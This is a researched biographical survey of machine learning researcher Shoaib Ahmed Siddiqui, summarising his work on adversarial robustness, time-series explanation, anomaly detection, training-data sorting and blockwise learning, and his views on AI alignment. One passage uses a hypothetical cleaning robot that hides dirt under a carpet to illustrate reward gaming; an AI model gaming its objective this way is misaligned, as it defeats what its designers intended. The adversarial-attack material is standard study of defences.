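# The research career of Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui

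## Education, posts and stated reasons for working on AI safety

Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui is a machine learning researcher who studied in Pakistan and Germany and then began a PhD at the University of Cambridge under David Krueger, a computer scientist who works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. Most of his papers concern deep neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and chatbots, and examine what these networks learn from their training data and how they behave when that data or their input is faulty. He and others, including Sara Hooker, developed a way to sort training examples by how a network learns them. In 2025 he and his co-authors showed that data that engineers believe they have removed from a model can come back. He has published only a few sentences about AI risk itself, in three undated profiles.

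### From Islamabad to Cambridge

According to his website, Siddiqui earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at NUST, a university in Islamabad, and a master's at TU Kaiserslautern, a technical university in Germany. During his master's, he also worked as a junior researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

The website gives no years, but his publications supply some. The page *Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui* on dblp, the main computer science bibliography, starts with a 2017 conference paper on a wearable seizure detector, which would fit his student days in Islamabad. By February 2018 he had released a preprint with Andreas Dengel and Sheraz Ahmed, his regular co-authors at DFKI, so he was probably in Kaiserslautern by then. He published with them on sensor data, scanned documents and medical images until 2022. One entry from that year, on solar panels in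 partial shade, is so unlike the rest of the list that it may be by someone else with the same name.

He also interned at NVIDIA Research in Santa Clara, where he worked with Thomas Breuel on adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately altered inputs from fooling a model. According to his Cambridge profile, the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui*, the internship came after his master's. The closest dated evidence is a July 2021 preprint with Breuel, on which Siddiqui still listed DFKI and Kaiserslautern as his affiliations.

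The start date of his PhD is less certain. His website still lists him as an "incoming" student and his Cambridge profile as a "first-year" one, but both descriptions are years out of date. His first paper with Krueger appeared in September 2022. His affiliation was Cambridge by April 2023, when *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel, 2023) reported on how networks recognise objects from unfamiliar viewpoints.

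Two papers suggest that Siddiqui may have had a second stay at NVIDIA. *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs* (2024), by Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues, and *Exploring the design space of deep-learning-based weather forecasting systems* (2024), by Siddiqui, Kossaifi and colleagues, each had seven authors, five of whom worked there. The weather models ran on 128 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, a lot of hardware for a university group. However, Siddiqui gave only Cambridge as his affiliation on both papers, and neither title page mentions an internship. The same is true of his work with Microsoft researchers that year.

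The latest dated public records are from 14 January 2026, when he and his co-authors revised *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) and *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024). His affiliation was still Cambridge. The public record shows no thesis or later post.

### Krueger's group and its move

At Cambridge, Krueger was an assistant professor in the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, with a group working on deep learning, AI alignment and AI safety. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people want and value. Krueger's listed interests included reward gaming, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended, and understanding how networks learn through "empirical theory". Siddiqui uses the same phrase for his own work, describing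 it as trying to understand deep learning systems before trying to maximise their performance. In practice, this means changing one thing about a network's data or training in a controlled experiment and measuring what happens.

In his profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Krueger writes that he entered the field because he was worried about the effects of advanced AI, including extinction. He calls the problem an unprecedented challenge of global coordination, and he thinks technical research "may play an important role, but is unlikely to play a decisive one". Siddiqui's own statements cover only technical remedies, not governance.

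Krueger returned around 2024 to Montreal, where he did his graduate studies. Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The October 2024 weather paper still lists him at Cambridge, while the 2025 unlearning paper lists him at Mila and Siddiqui at Cambridge. Author lists do not record who supervises whom, so the different affiliations are not evidence that Siddiqui changed supervisors.

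### Training, loss and adversarial examples

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, arranged in layers, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. The network receives an example, such as a photograph labelled "cat", and outputs a probability for each possible label. The training program then calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For classification, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for "cat" gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program uses calculus to find which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, makes a small adjustment, and repeats the process over the whole dataset many times.

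The same calculus can produce an adversarial example, an input slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. The attacker changes the pixels rather than the weights, in the direction that increases the loss. A limit on the size of the change keeps the picture looking the same to a person. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates such images throughout training and trains the network to label them correctly.

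In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the paper closest to the internship's subject, Siddiqui and Breuel investigated which layers of a network make it vulnerable to these attacks. Early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and textures, and late layers combine these into whole objects. Engineers often reuse the early layers of an existing network and retrain only the late ones because that takes less computation. If the vulnerability lay in the late layers, retraining only those layers would also work as a defence.

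The two researchers divided standard image classifiers into six modules, froze some of them, reset the others to random weights and retrained those. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, each pixel could change by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. Adversarially retraining the early modules made an ordinary network much harder to fool, but retraining only the late modules this way did not. When the researchers retrained only the first two modules of a hardened network on ordinary images, the network lost its robustness, while its accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

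The pattern is less clear on larger images. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the middle modules mattered too. The researchers tested only one architecture there, using a one-step form of adversarial training that takes less compute. They also knew that stronger attacks existed than the one they used for evaluation. That matters little for comparing layers, but it means their accuracy figures don't show how safe the hardened networks would be in use.

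The two NVIDIA papers of 2024 are less closely related to safety. The one on depth pruning is about making language models cheaper to run by deleting parts of them. These models are stacks of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each word's representation separately. Siddiqui and his co-authors could delete up to a third of the attention layers in Mistral 7b, a model with seven billion weights, without lowering its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Feed-forward layers were harder to remove without harm. Deleting even one whole block seriously lowered performance on GSM-8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed this.

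For the weather paper, the team trained many kinds of network on the same global weather records from 1980 to 2016, tested them on 2018, and varied one design decision at a time. Networks tied to a fixed map grid beat the more flexible designs that can work at any resolution. Ten-day forecasts improved most with extra training on sequences of several steps, in which the model builds on its own earlier predictions. Self-supervised pretraining, a first round of training on a task built from the data itself, gave no benefit over direct training on forecasts. The team gave every model the same short training schedule and did not tune the settings for each design, so some of the weaker designs might do better with longer training or tuning.

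### What he has said about AI risk

Siddiqui gives his fullest account of why he works on AI safety in the Future of Life Institute's *Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui*, where he answers a question about why he cares about existential safety. He argues that as AI systems become more capable, people will need to make sure that they act in accordance with human values. A model might learn these values implicitly, but he expects that they "will most likely have to be injected via explicit mechanisms". He says failure could be catastrophic and could even threaten humanity's existence. He does not explain how the catastrophe would happen or why implicit learning would probably be insufficient.

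A more unusual research interest he lists there is developing more biologically plausible systems to learn how values could be "hard-coded into the model directly" instead of learned from data. He reasons that humans "seem to have a moral compass that guides them independently of their world knowledge". For example, a person can know a great deal about poisons and have no inclination to use them. If knowledge and values are separate in this way, a designer could fix a model's values and leave its knowledge to training.

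On his website he makes the related but weaker claim that systems modelled on human intelligence can take on human preferences and values more naturally. He suggests that most simple alignment problems come from drastic differences between how brains and artificial systems process information. Adversarial examples fit this well, since a change that no person would notice can make a network misclassify an image of a cat. But the claim does not require hard-coding anything, because a brain-like system might still learn its values from experience by drawing the same lessons a person would.

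The main objection to building values into a system is that nobody knows how to write them down. Words like "harm" and "fairness" depend on context in ways that no list of rules has captured, and a capable system that pursues an incomplete rule will find the cases the rule leaves out. A cleaning robot rewarded for the absence of visible dirt may learn to push the dirt under the carpet. This problem, called reward gaming, is on Krueger's list of interests and is a large part of why researchers turned to training models on human judgements instead of hand-written objectives.

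A defender of Siddiqui's idea can reply that "built in" values could be dispositions rather than rules. Infants may well be born without a moral code but with dispositions, such as distress at another's crying, that shape what they later learn. A designer could similarly aim for a starting structure that makes some values easier to acquire than others. Learning from human judgements has a similar problem, because a model can learn to please the people who grade it without learning what they actually wanted.

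The reply has some force, but it supports the claim on the website better than the one about hard-coding. If dispositions need experience to fill them in, values come partly from data. No one has found the brain structure that a designer would need to copy. Human moral compasses also vary with upbringing and sometimes fail badly, so even a faithful copy would not settle the matter.

The third statement, in his Cambridge profile, describes his actual work, which as far as alignment goes is on "the myopic problem of robustness". Calling the problem myopic, or short-sighted, acknowledges that it is only the near-term part of alignment. Robustness concerns whether a model keeps working when its inputs or training data are corrupted, and a model could pass every test of this while reliably pursuing the wrong goal. The work still bears on alignment, because good behaviour is not worth much if a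 few altered pixels or tampered training examples can undo it.

All three statements seem to date from around the start of his PhD, and he may think differently now. His papers have followed the third far more closely than the first two. In the papers on dblp's list, which runs to September 2024, he doesn't attempt to build moral values into a model. The closest are two 2019 papers from his DFKI years, on which he was second author, about building experts' knowledge into neural networks.

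## Explaining and testing neural networks for sensor data at DFKI

Much of Siddiqui's work at DFKI dealt with time series, which are measurements taken over time, such as a machine's temperature, a heartbeat trace or the traffic on an internet link. He belonged to a group around Andreas Dengel and Sheraz Ahmed, and often wrote papers with Dominique Mercier and Mohsin Munir. Between 2018 and 2021 the group built tools to explain the outputs of neural networks for such data, measured how easily changes to the data could make the networks give wrong outputs, and trained networks to detect faults.

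The explanations mostly took the form of attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. When a network labels a photograph "cat", anyone can check on a heat map whether the highest scores fall on the cat or on the sofa. A heat map over a torque curve might highlight time steps 31 to 34, and only someone who knows the machine can judge whether those steps should matter. The inside of the network is even harder to show. Filters in the early layers of an image network often look like edges or patches of colour, but a filter for sensor data is a short list of numbers that resembles nothing familiar.

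### TSViz

*TSViz* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for inspecting convolutional networks that process time series. Each layer of such a network contains filters, small sets of weights that slide along the series and respond strongly where the data match a certain pattern. The tool scores the input points and filters, groups similar filters, and helps the user find filters to delete.

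For each input value, TSViz calculates how much a filter's response, or the network's final output, would change if that value changed slightly. It uses the same calculus as training, applied to the input values instead of the weights. The size of that change, ignoring its sign, is the input point's score. TSViz then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 so that users can compare filters.

To score a filter, TSViz works from the other end of the network. It calculates how much the final output would change if the filter's response changed slightly at each position, and adds up the sizes of these effects:

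importance = Σⱼ |∂(output) / ∂aⱼ|

Here aⱼ is the filter's response at position j.

Grouping the filters takes an extra step, because two filters can respond to the same pattern at slightly different moments. A point-by-point comparison would make them look unrelated. TSViz therefore uses dynamic time warping, a method that stretches and compresses two sequences to find their best alignment. It fills in a table of the lowest cost of aligning the first i values of one sequence with the first j values of the other:

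cost(i, j) = distance(i, j) + min{cost(i−1, j), cost(i, j−1), cost(i−1, j−1)}

The last entry measures how different the two filters are. TSViz starts with every filter in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups. It suggests a number of groups by checking, for each possible number, how close the filters are to their own group compared with the other groups.

The researchers averaged each filter's importance over the training set to decide which filters to prune. They deleted the least important first, then briefly retrained the network to compensate.

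They tried all this on two networks. One forecast internet traffic from 50 past readings, and the other checked 60,000 synthetic sequences of machine pressure, temperature and torque readings for anomalies. The researchers had inserted anomalies at random but never in the pressure signal, so a good network should ignore pressure. The trained network did rely mostly on temperature and torque. They also found that most filters contributed nothing to any given prediction, although which ones varied with the input, and that many filters duplicated one another.

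The team checked the importance scores by deleting single filters from the traffic network without retraining it. Deleting the least important filter in a layer raised the forecasting error by at most 0.05%. Deleting the most important one raised it by 222% in the first layer, 381% in the second and 8,002% in the third, which is closest to the output. This is good evidence that the scores can distinguish useless filters from important ones, but the test covered only the highest- and lowest-ranked filters in one network. Deleting the lowest-ranked filter in the second or third layer did not change the reported error. Those filters were probably inactive, and almost any reasonable score would have found them.

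The scores for input points look less reliable. The traffic network received both the traffic and its rate of change, and according to the scores, most filters responded mainly to the traffic. But when the researchers altered an input step by step to shift the forecast, most of the alteration was to the rate of change. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were unstable because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes around one input.

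They also proved that the scores vanish when a classifier is completely certain. The last step of a two-class network typically turns a number into a probability p, and the slope of that step is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99, and zero at exactly 1, so every input point then scores zero. The team suggested softening the probabilities slightly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem and a more thorough remedy, which is to add up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

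DFKI's *TSViz* website offers the tool as a dashboard with three levels of detail, the simplest for people with no deep learning experience. The paper argues that users will understand the explanations because they refer to familiar inputs and outputs, but the team did not test this with users.

### TSInsight

Three years later the group was more critical of gradients. In *TSInsight*, Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues (2021) wrote that TSViz and a similar method gave few useful insights because gradients are so noisy. They instead trained a second network to remove everything from the input that the classifier does not need.

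The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into an internal code and then reconstructs the input from it. The researchers first trained the autoencoder to copy the data. Then they placed it in front of a finished classifier, so that the classifier received only the reconstruction, and trained the autoencoder further while keeping the classifier fixed. Writing x for the original input, x̂ for the reconstruction and y for the correct label, this second round of training minimises

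average of ( L(Φ(x̂), y) + γ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖x̂‖₁ ) + λ‖W‖²

- L(Φ(x̂), y) is the loss of the classifier Φ on the reconstruction. It penalises the autoencoder for removing anything the classifier needs.
- γ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared difference between input and reconstruction. Without it, the surviving parts drifted out of line with the original signal.
- β‖x̂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the reconstruction. It pushes every point towards zero unless keeping the point reduces one of the other terms.
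- λ‖W‖² keeps the autoencoder's weights W small, a standard precaution against overfitting.

The numbers γ, β and λ set how much each term counts. After training, the size of the reconstruction at each point is that point's attribution score. As a result, a reading that matters because it is close to zero, for example because a sensor has gone quiet, wrongly gets a low score.

The researchers compared TSInsight with other attribution methods on eight datasets. In what they called a suppression test, they kept only the points that a method ranked highest, suppressed the rest, and measured the classifier's accuracy. TSInsight was clearly best on four datasets. A much simpler method, which masks a few points at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence drops, was among the strongest competitors throughout. Putting the autoencoder in front of the classifier changed accuracy only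 slightly, with effects ranging from a loss of 1.9 percentage points on foetal heart recordings to a gain of 1.5 on car engine data.

The comparison somewhat favoured TSInsight because its training rewards inputs that are mostly zero but still classified correctly, which is close to what the suppression test measures. The researchers also tuned γ and β by hand for each dataset, and called this a major limitation because no simple score defines a good balance between accuracy and clarity.

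They presented TSInsight as both a local and a global explanation method, since an autoencoder trained on a whole dataset reflects what the classifier needs in general as well as in one case. According to *INSIGHTS* (2026), the field still lacks a reliable global explanation method that works for any type of time-series model.

### How researchers judge attribution now

Newer work gives reasons to doubt the tests behind TSViz and TSInsight. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of evaluating attribution methods. They made synthetic series by adding one known pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, to random noise. The two classes differed only in how strong or how long the pattern was. For each attribution method, including plain gradients, they measured whether the high scores fell on the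 known pattern. They also ran a perturbation test, which replaces the highest-ranked points with zeros or noise and checks whether the classifier's confidence falls more than when the lowest-ranked points are replaced.

The two grades often contradicted each other and correlated only weakly. TSInsight's suppression test closely resembles the perturbation test, so its wins on four datasets do not establish that it found the right points. The disagreement doesn't prove that perturbation tests are wrong, though, because the known pattern marks where the evidence lies in the data, and a network may use only part of it. For example, if a level shift lasts 60 steps, a network might need only its edge. An attribution method that highlighted the edge alone would then correctly show what the network used but score badly against the known pattern.

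Current papers therefore tend to combine tests. *AnchorMoE* (2026) uses synthetic data with known evidence, and for real data it trains a new classifier on only the highest-ranked 20% of time steps. *TimeSliver* (2026) also retrains, on four architectures, because the result depends on how the experimenter fills in the missing points, a concern for which it cites a 2019 paper led by Sara Hooker, later Siddiqui's co-author. Retraining avoids a problem that Siddiqui's team noticed in 2021: a classifier can fail on a suppressed input simply because it has never seen one like it. However, a retrained classifier shows which points contain useful information, and the original classifier may have relied on others.

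The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) has made the checks easier. It generates synthetic series and scores attributions against them in several ways, such as by the share of the total attribution that falls inside the true pattern. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises researchers to treat no single measure as authoritative and to report where the measures disagree. The DFKI group already had suitable data in its synthetic machine readings, where it knew the position of every anomaly, but it used them mainly to inspect examples by eye.

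### Testing defences against altered data

The TSViz paper also included an early test of adversarial examples for time series. A slight change to one anomalous sequence cut the network's estimated probability of an anomaly from 96% to 36%. In 2020 Siddiqui, Dengel and Ahmed compared several defences that other researchers had developed for images.

They reported results on 2,858 recordings of handwritten characters, captured as pen movement and pressure, which a network had to sort into 20 classes. Because sensor readings, unlike pixels, often have no fixed range, the researchers first rescaled the data to a standard deviation of 1. An attacker could then change each reading by up to 0.3. They used five attacks of varying strength, some with full access to the network and others with access only to its outputs.

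Ordinary training gave 98.2% accuracy on unaltered recordings and almost 0% under the worst attack. Adversarial training made the network far more robust but lowered its accuracy on unaltered recordings by about three percentage points. A related defence called TRADES penalises the network when its predictions for the original and altered versions of a recording differ. A stronger penalty made the network more robust but reduced its accuracy on unaltered recordings, down to 88.6% at the heaviest setting. Extra layers meant to filter out noise helped only in combination with TRADES.

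The researchers concluded that defences designed for images protect time-series classifiers about equally well. They published results for only this dataset, though they said others gave consistent results, and left forecasting networks for future work. The limit of 0.3 is also hard to interpret, because a small enough change to an image is invisible, but nobody checked whether an engineer would notice these changes in a sensor reading. The finding on adversarial training has held up fairly well. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) still counts adversarial training among the strongest defences, but notes that it needs a lot of computing power and often protects poorly against unfamiliar attacks.

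### Detecting anomalies

Siddiqui also co-authored two papers on anomaly detection, the search for data that do not fit the usual pattern. Labelled examples of faults are rare, so the methods in both papers learn what normal data look like and flag whatever deviates.

*DeepAnT* (Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2018) detects anomalies by forecasting. A small convolutional network learns to predict the next value of a series from a window of recent ones. The anomaly score is the distance between the forecast and the actual value, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This can catch a reading that would be normal at another time, such as low traffic at the usual daily peak. The training data can contain some anomalies, but if they make up more than about 5% of it, the network starts to learn them as normal.

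The team evaluated 15 methods on 433 series from ten datasets. On Yahoo's benchmark, DeepAnT came first in two of the four parts, both synthetic, and second in the other two, including the only one with real data, which came from Yahoo's login records. On another benchmark, from the company Numenta, DeepAnT scored 2 to 13 times as high as the best competitor, depending on the type of data. But that benchmark also labels hundreds of ordinary points around each anomaly as anomalous, so every method appears to miss most of the labelled points, which makes the margin less impressive. Munir and colleagues named adversarial examples as perhaps one of the most severe limits on using DeepAnT where security matters.

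The other paper, *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018), by Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, is about images. Siddiqui was fifth of its eight authors. The method trains a network φ to map every normal example xᵢ close to a fixed point c, by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance from c over n training examples, and the second keeps the weights Wₗ of each layer l small. The anomaly score of a new example is its squared distance from c. The network has to learn what normal examples share in order to bring them all near one point, so an unusual example should land further away.

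A network can also reduce its distance from c to zero by ignoring its input and always outputting c, but then it detects nothing. Ruff and colleagues proved that several common design choices allow this. Before this training began, they therefore fixed c at the average of the network's outputs on some of the data. They also removed the constant terms that networks usually add in each layer.

They measured performance as the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, where guessing gives 50%. With one handwritten digit as the normal class and the other nine as anomalies, the method scored between 88% and 99.7%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it scored from 51% for birds to 76% for ships, and older methods did better on three of the ten classes. They also tested whether it could detect adversarial examples among pictures of stop signs, and it scored 80.3%,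 against 79.1% for an autoencoder. That difference means little because the test had only 20 adversarial images.

Siddiqui's other main subject at DFKI was document images. His papers on dblp include work on finding tables in scanned pages and recovering their rows and columns (2018 and 2019), and on sorting documents by type (2021 and 2022), including one that used self-supervised learning.

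## Sorting training data with Sara Hooker and training in blocks with Yann LeCun

Siddiqui's first paper with Krueger is about finding bad examples in datasets too large for people to check by hand. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) sorted training examples by how a network's loss on each one changed during training. Siddiqui, Krueger and Nitarshan Rajkumar were at Cambridge, and their co-authors were Tegan Maharaj at the University of Toronto and Sara Hooker at Cohere for AI, the AI company Cohere's research lab. Krueger and Maharaj had co-written a 2017 paper on what deep networks memorise, and Hooker had worked on which examples are difficult for networks. The team presented the paper as a talk at ICLR 2023, a leading machine learning conference, which listed it as a "top 25%" paper.

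### Examples that are hard for different reasons

Large datasets contain wrong labels, damaged images and unusual but correct examples, usually with no record of which is which. A network tends to have a high loss on all three. Some engineers delete high-loss examples as probable labelling errors, which also discards the unusual but correct ones. Others train on them more, assuming they are difficult but worth learning, which reinforces any wrong labels.

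Training dynamics, or how a model's loss on each training example changes during training, provide more information than a single loss value. *Dataset Cartography*, by Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, had measured a model's confidence in the correct label and how much that confidence varied during one training run on language data. These measures can separate easy, hard and ambiguous examples, but they don't show why an example is hard. It may be mislabeled, or it may be atypical, meaning that a model usually gets it wrong unless that example was in its training data.

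### Comparing loss curves

The method, called MAP-D, starts with probes, which are examples whose kind the researchers already know. They made most of the probes automatically. Some were images with random labels, some were images with added noise that were still mostly recognisable, and some were pure noise with random labels. For typical and atypical probes, they took images with the highest and lowest "consistency scores". Other researchers had calculated these scores to estimate how often a network classifies an image correctly when that image is missing from its training data.

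Siddiqui and his co-authors put 250 probes of each kind into the training set and recorded the loss on every example after each epoch, a full pass over the data. After t epochs, each example has a curve of t losses. The distance between an example's curve s and a probe's curve g is

d(s, g) = √[(s₁ − g₁)² + … + (sₜ − gₜ)²]

For each example, MAP-D finds the 20 probes with the nearest curves. If 15 of these probes are atypical and five have random labels, it gives the example a 75% probability of being atypical and a 25% probability of being mislabelled.

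In an invented example with three epochs and only one probe of each kind, the task is to classify a photograph labelled "digital watch".

| | Loss, epoch 1 | Loss, epoch 2 | Loss, epoch 3 | Distance from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Typical probe | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.67 |
| Atypical probe | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Random-label probe | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.05 |

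After the first epoch, the photograph is almost as close to the random-label probe as to the atypical one. By the third, the network has largely learned the photograph, but its loss on the random-label probe is still high because other images don't support the wrong label. MAP-D therefore classes the photograph as atypical, so an engineer would have reason to keep it.

### What MAP-D found

The researchers used six image datasets. On ImageNet, they tested MAP-D on new probes made in the same way as the originals. It identified the right kind about 82% of the time among the four kinds easiest to separate, and about 78% among all six. Guessing would give 25% and 17%.

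These figures show that MAP-D recognises faults the researchers created. For naturally occurring faults, the evidence is mostly example pictures. Images that matched the random-label probes included wrongly labelled watches and scenes with several objects, but the team did not count how many matches were real errors. The category names can also be misleading. The *Metadata Archaeology* website describes the images that matched corrupted probes as slightly more complex than typical ones, without mentioning corruption. Their loss curves resembled those of corrupted images, but apparently for a different reason.

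The team also tested several practical uses:

- **Correcting labels.** During training, they replaced each label with a mixture of the given label and the network's own prediction, weighted by the probability that the given label was right. On CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, this generally worked as well as specialised methods. With extremely high levels of wrong labels, it reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 47% for one specialised method, and 16.5% against 6.5% on CIFAR-100.
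- **Choosing what to train on.** From each batch of 320 clothing photographs from the web, they trained on the 32 that the network had not yet learned but that looked correctly labelled. Training was almost ten times as fast as with random selection, although choosing the 32 still meant calculating the loss on all 320.
- **Finding minority groups.** In a dataset of bird photographs, a network can learn to rely on the background and then fail on the few birds in unusual surroundings. MAP-D found such examples as well as or better than an earlier method that flags whatever the network still gets wrong early in training. But here the probes were a full validation set in which the groups were already known.

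MAP-D's main limit is that someone has to choose the kinds in advance. It always matches an example to one of them, even if the real problem is something else. For instance, a duplicated photograph would probably count as typical because the network learns it quickly. Siddiqui and his co-authors acknowledged that the method also fails when two kinds have similar curves, and that they had tested it only on images. Finding typical and atypical probes in a new dataset also takes a lot of computation, since calculating consistency scores means training many networks on different parts of the data.

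### Later work on loss curves

Other researchers have continued to look for labelling errors in loss curves, though not always with MAP-D. Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, sorted loss curves into two groups without any probes. They used 10,788 photographs of the retina and deliberately reversed the labels of 648. The method flagged 980 images, of which 488 had reversed labels and 492 had correct ones. A doctor would therefore need to review only those 980 images instead of the full set. The errors it missed were often in blurred images or ones with very small lesions. Doctors are likely to mislabel the same kinds of images, so the method may do worse in practice than on labels reversed at random.

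Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, averaged the loss on each video frame across saved versions of a model that had never trained on that video. In recordings of surgery, a wrongly labelled frame had a higher average loss than a correct one 92% of the time. For a frame from a step in the wrong order, the figure was 78.5%. They warned that rare but correct frames can also have a high loss. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports the same confusion in medical images when researchers track a model's uncertainty instead of its loss. It is still difficult to tell a wrong label from an unusual example, which is the problem MAP-D's probes were meant to address.

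Researchers have used the loss curves of language models mainly to study how the models learn. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups examples by when their loss changes, to find skills that don't show up in the average loss. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes a million loss curves for single tokens, the words or word fragments that a model predicts. The loss on a token typically drops within a fairly short stretch of training, but the timing of the drop varies widely between tokens. MAP-D also inspired a defence against poisoned data, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024). Siddiqui's work on unlearning again involves atypical examples.

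### Backpropagation and its alternatives

The second paper is closer to Siddiqui's interest in human-inspired systems. In *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a large image network in separate pieces. Their co-authors were Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks then at Meta and New York University, and Stéphane Deny of Aalto University in Finland. LeCun and Deny had helped develop Barlow Twins, the loss used in most of the experiments.

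Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each weight in a network affects the loss. A weight in an early layer affects the loss only through all the layers after it, so the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. For a network in four parts with outputs h₁ to h₄, the effect of the first part's weights W₁ on the loss L is

∂L/∂W₁ = ∂L/∂h₄ · ∂h₄/∂h₃ · ∂h₃/∂h₂ · ∂h₂/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂W₁

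The computer has to keep the layers' outputs in memory until the backward calculation reaches them, and sending signals back through the whole network takes time and energy. Many neuroscientists also doubt that brains learn this way, because the error signal would need a long return path whose connection strengths match those of the forward path. Some researchers therefore look for local learning rules, which adjust each part of a network using only nearby information.

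### A separate loss for each block

Siddiqui and his co-authors divided ResNet-50, a standard image network, into four blocks. Each block passes its output to the next, but no error signal travels back across the boundary. The first block's weights therefore depend only on the first block's own loss, L₁:

∂L₁/∂W₁ = ∂L₁/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂W₁

Using image labels for each block's loss worked poorly. The early blocks became better at classification but threw away details that later blocks could have used. The researchers turned instead to self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels.

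In Barlow Twins, the task is to recognise what stays the same when an image changes superficially. The training program makes two versions of each image, A and B, by randomly cropping it and altering its colours. A small extra network turns the block's output for each version into a list of numbers, z. The program then measures how strongly number i for version A correlates with number j for version B across a batch of images b:

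Cᵢⱼ = Σ_b zᴬ_{b,i} zᴮ_{b,j} / ( √Σ_b (zᴬ_{b,i})² · √Σ_b (zᴮ_{b,j})² )

The loss is

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} Cᵢⱼ²

The first term is small when each number is the same for both versions. With that term alone, every number could carry the same information, so the second term penalises correlations between different numbers. The constant λ, normally 0.0051, sets the balance between the two terms.

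After this training, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output, this time with labels. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet shows how useful the network's features are.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blocks trained one after another | 67.12% |
| All blocks trained at the same time | 68.84% |
| The same, with expanded block outputs | 70.15% |
| The same, with added noise | 70.48% |
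| Whole network, end to end | 71.57% |

Expanding the outputs helped because the first block produces only 256 features, while the last produces 2,048. An extra layer brought every block's output to 2,048 features before the loss calculation. The researchers also added noise to the signals entering each block, which may have kept early blocks from specialising too soon.

The first block mattered most. Merging it with the second raised accuracy from 68.84% to 70.14%, even without the expanded outputs or the noise. Attempts to give early blocks easier work failed. In one, the researchers sent low-loss examples to early blocks and high-loss ones to later blocks, an idea close to *Metadata Archaeology*, and accuracy fell significantly.

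The gap between the two networks was small on ordinary images but larger on images with blur, noise and similar damage, where the blockwise network's average error rate was 65.68%, against 62.81% for the end-to-end one. Training one block at a time could save memory, but Siddiqui and his co-authors said that the method had no practical advantage yet.

### What the gap says about brains

The result shows that a network can learn good visual features without an error signal that passes through all its layers. This weakens the argument that brains must do something like full backpropagation because nothing else works on a large scale.

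The blockwise training result is not evidence that brains learn in blocks, because each block still contains about 9 to 18 layers and is trained with ordinary backpropagation. The loss also compares every feature in a layer with every other, whereas a purely local rule would use only neighbouring neurons. Since merging two blocks improved accuracy, the researchers expected the gap with end-to-end training to widen if they used more, smaller blocks, and concluded that their approach would not succeed as a purely local rule.

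### Wider networks, video and language

Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, found a partial solution to this problem. They trained networks of four and eight layers one layer at a time on CIFAR-10, with the Barlow Twins loss. Narrow networks did much worse this way than with end-to-end training, but the gap shrank as the layers became wider. At 32 times the standard width, the four-layer network did better when trained layer by layer, partly because the end-to-end version got worse late in training. In one run, the end-to-end version's accuracy fell from a peak of 77.43% to 75.39%, while the layer-by-layer version reached 78.29% and stayed close to it.

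Mansur and Zylberberg suggest this could help explain why brains are wide and shallow compared with artificial networks. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence comes from small networks and tiny images, and their loss still compares all the features in a layer.

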